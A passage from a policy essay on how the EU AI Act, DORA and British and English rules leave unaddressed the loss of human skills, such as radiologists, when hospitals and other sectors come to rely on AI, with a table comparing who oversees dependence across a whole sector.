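The law gives these groups little help. Article 26 of the Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing high-risk AI at work, but employers won't need their agreement. The duty to inform people when AI helps to make decisions about them covers only the uses the Act lists, which don't include reading patients' scans. Marciniak points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions, which supports treating the introduction of AI as something to negotiate. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law, so not every decision by a private employer gives workers grounds for a legal claim.

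Asking more of users than this can make them responsible for problems they can't solve. In the 2000s the oil company BP encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprints, which drew attention to their habits and away from what BP sold. Small individual remedies may also weaken support for larger ones. In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Advice to "use AI responsibly" might similarly weaken support for training radiologists, though nobody seems to have tested this.

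Individual remedies can also harm the people who adopt them. If AI finds more cancers than doctors working alone, a patient who insists that only a doctor read the scan helps preserve the doctor's skill but accepts a greater risk of a missed tumour. Patients have no duty to take that risk for the sake of the region.

Doctors who oversee AI can also bear too much of the burden. Under Article 14, they are supposed to remain aware of their own automation bias, which is difficult for someone checking hundreds of AI scan readings a day when nearly all of them are right. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that many people treat human oversight as a panacea. If a hospital gives a doctor too little time to check the AI's work, the doctor's signature mainly protects the hospital.

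Users bear some responsibility too, since developers build what people want and nobody forces anyone to ask a chatbot for advice. A doctor who has time can form an opinion before looking at the AI's, and a student can attempt an essay before asking for help. But these duties depend on having a real choice. A patient whose hospital has no radiologists has no such choice, and a doctor with thirty seconds per scan has little.

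### Does anyone answer for a whole sector?

Most of these rules concern one system, one contract or one organisation. The table shows how far each goes beyond that.

| Rule | What it examines | Applies to the region's hospitals? | Who watches the whole sector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | One AI system and its overseers | From August 2028, with exemptions | Nobody |
| Data Act | One customer's contract | Yes, for online services | Nobody |
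| DORA | One financial firm's suppliers, and suppliers that many firms share | No | EU financial supervisors, for shared suppliers |
| British rules for finance | One firm's services, and suppliers that many firms share | No | The Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulators |

Finance comes closest to having somebody answerable. Under DORA, EU supervisors designate technology suppliers on which the financial system as a whole depends and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. In Britain, the Treasury can designate *critical third parties*, whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected large AI and cloud companies to be among them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to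 the financial system as a whole, warned in 2025 about many firms relying on the same few AI providers.

But these bodies are mainly concerned with suppliers. They would notice if every bank used the same model to assess loans, but they might not notice if banks used ten different models and no longer employed anyone who could assess a loan without one. No rule requires them to count such people. Even the best existing regime therefore deals with how a sector would leave a vendor, without ensuring that it could stop using AI.

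Some health systems make someone responsible for the supply of trained staff. Since 2012, English law has required the health secretary to ensure there is an effective system for planning and delivering the training of health workers. A 2022 act also requires a report, at least every five years, on how that system assesses and meets the need for staff. In 2010, the US Congress created a National Health Care Workforce Commission for a similar purpose but never funded it, and the commission never met. The EU could not easily impose such a duty, because its treaties leave the organisation of health care to the member states.

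England's law doesn't mention AI, and the agency that approves medical devices has no duty to assess how they will affect training. One official can therefore know how many AI scan readers are on the market while another knows how many radiologists are in training, and neither has to put the two numbers together. A short amendment could give the health secretary that task, and a lay-led body of the kind Browne proposes could check the result. The report would have to appear much more often, though, because the region's sixteenth hospital could stop hiring and the programme could close years before the next report was due.
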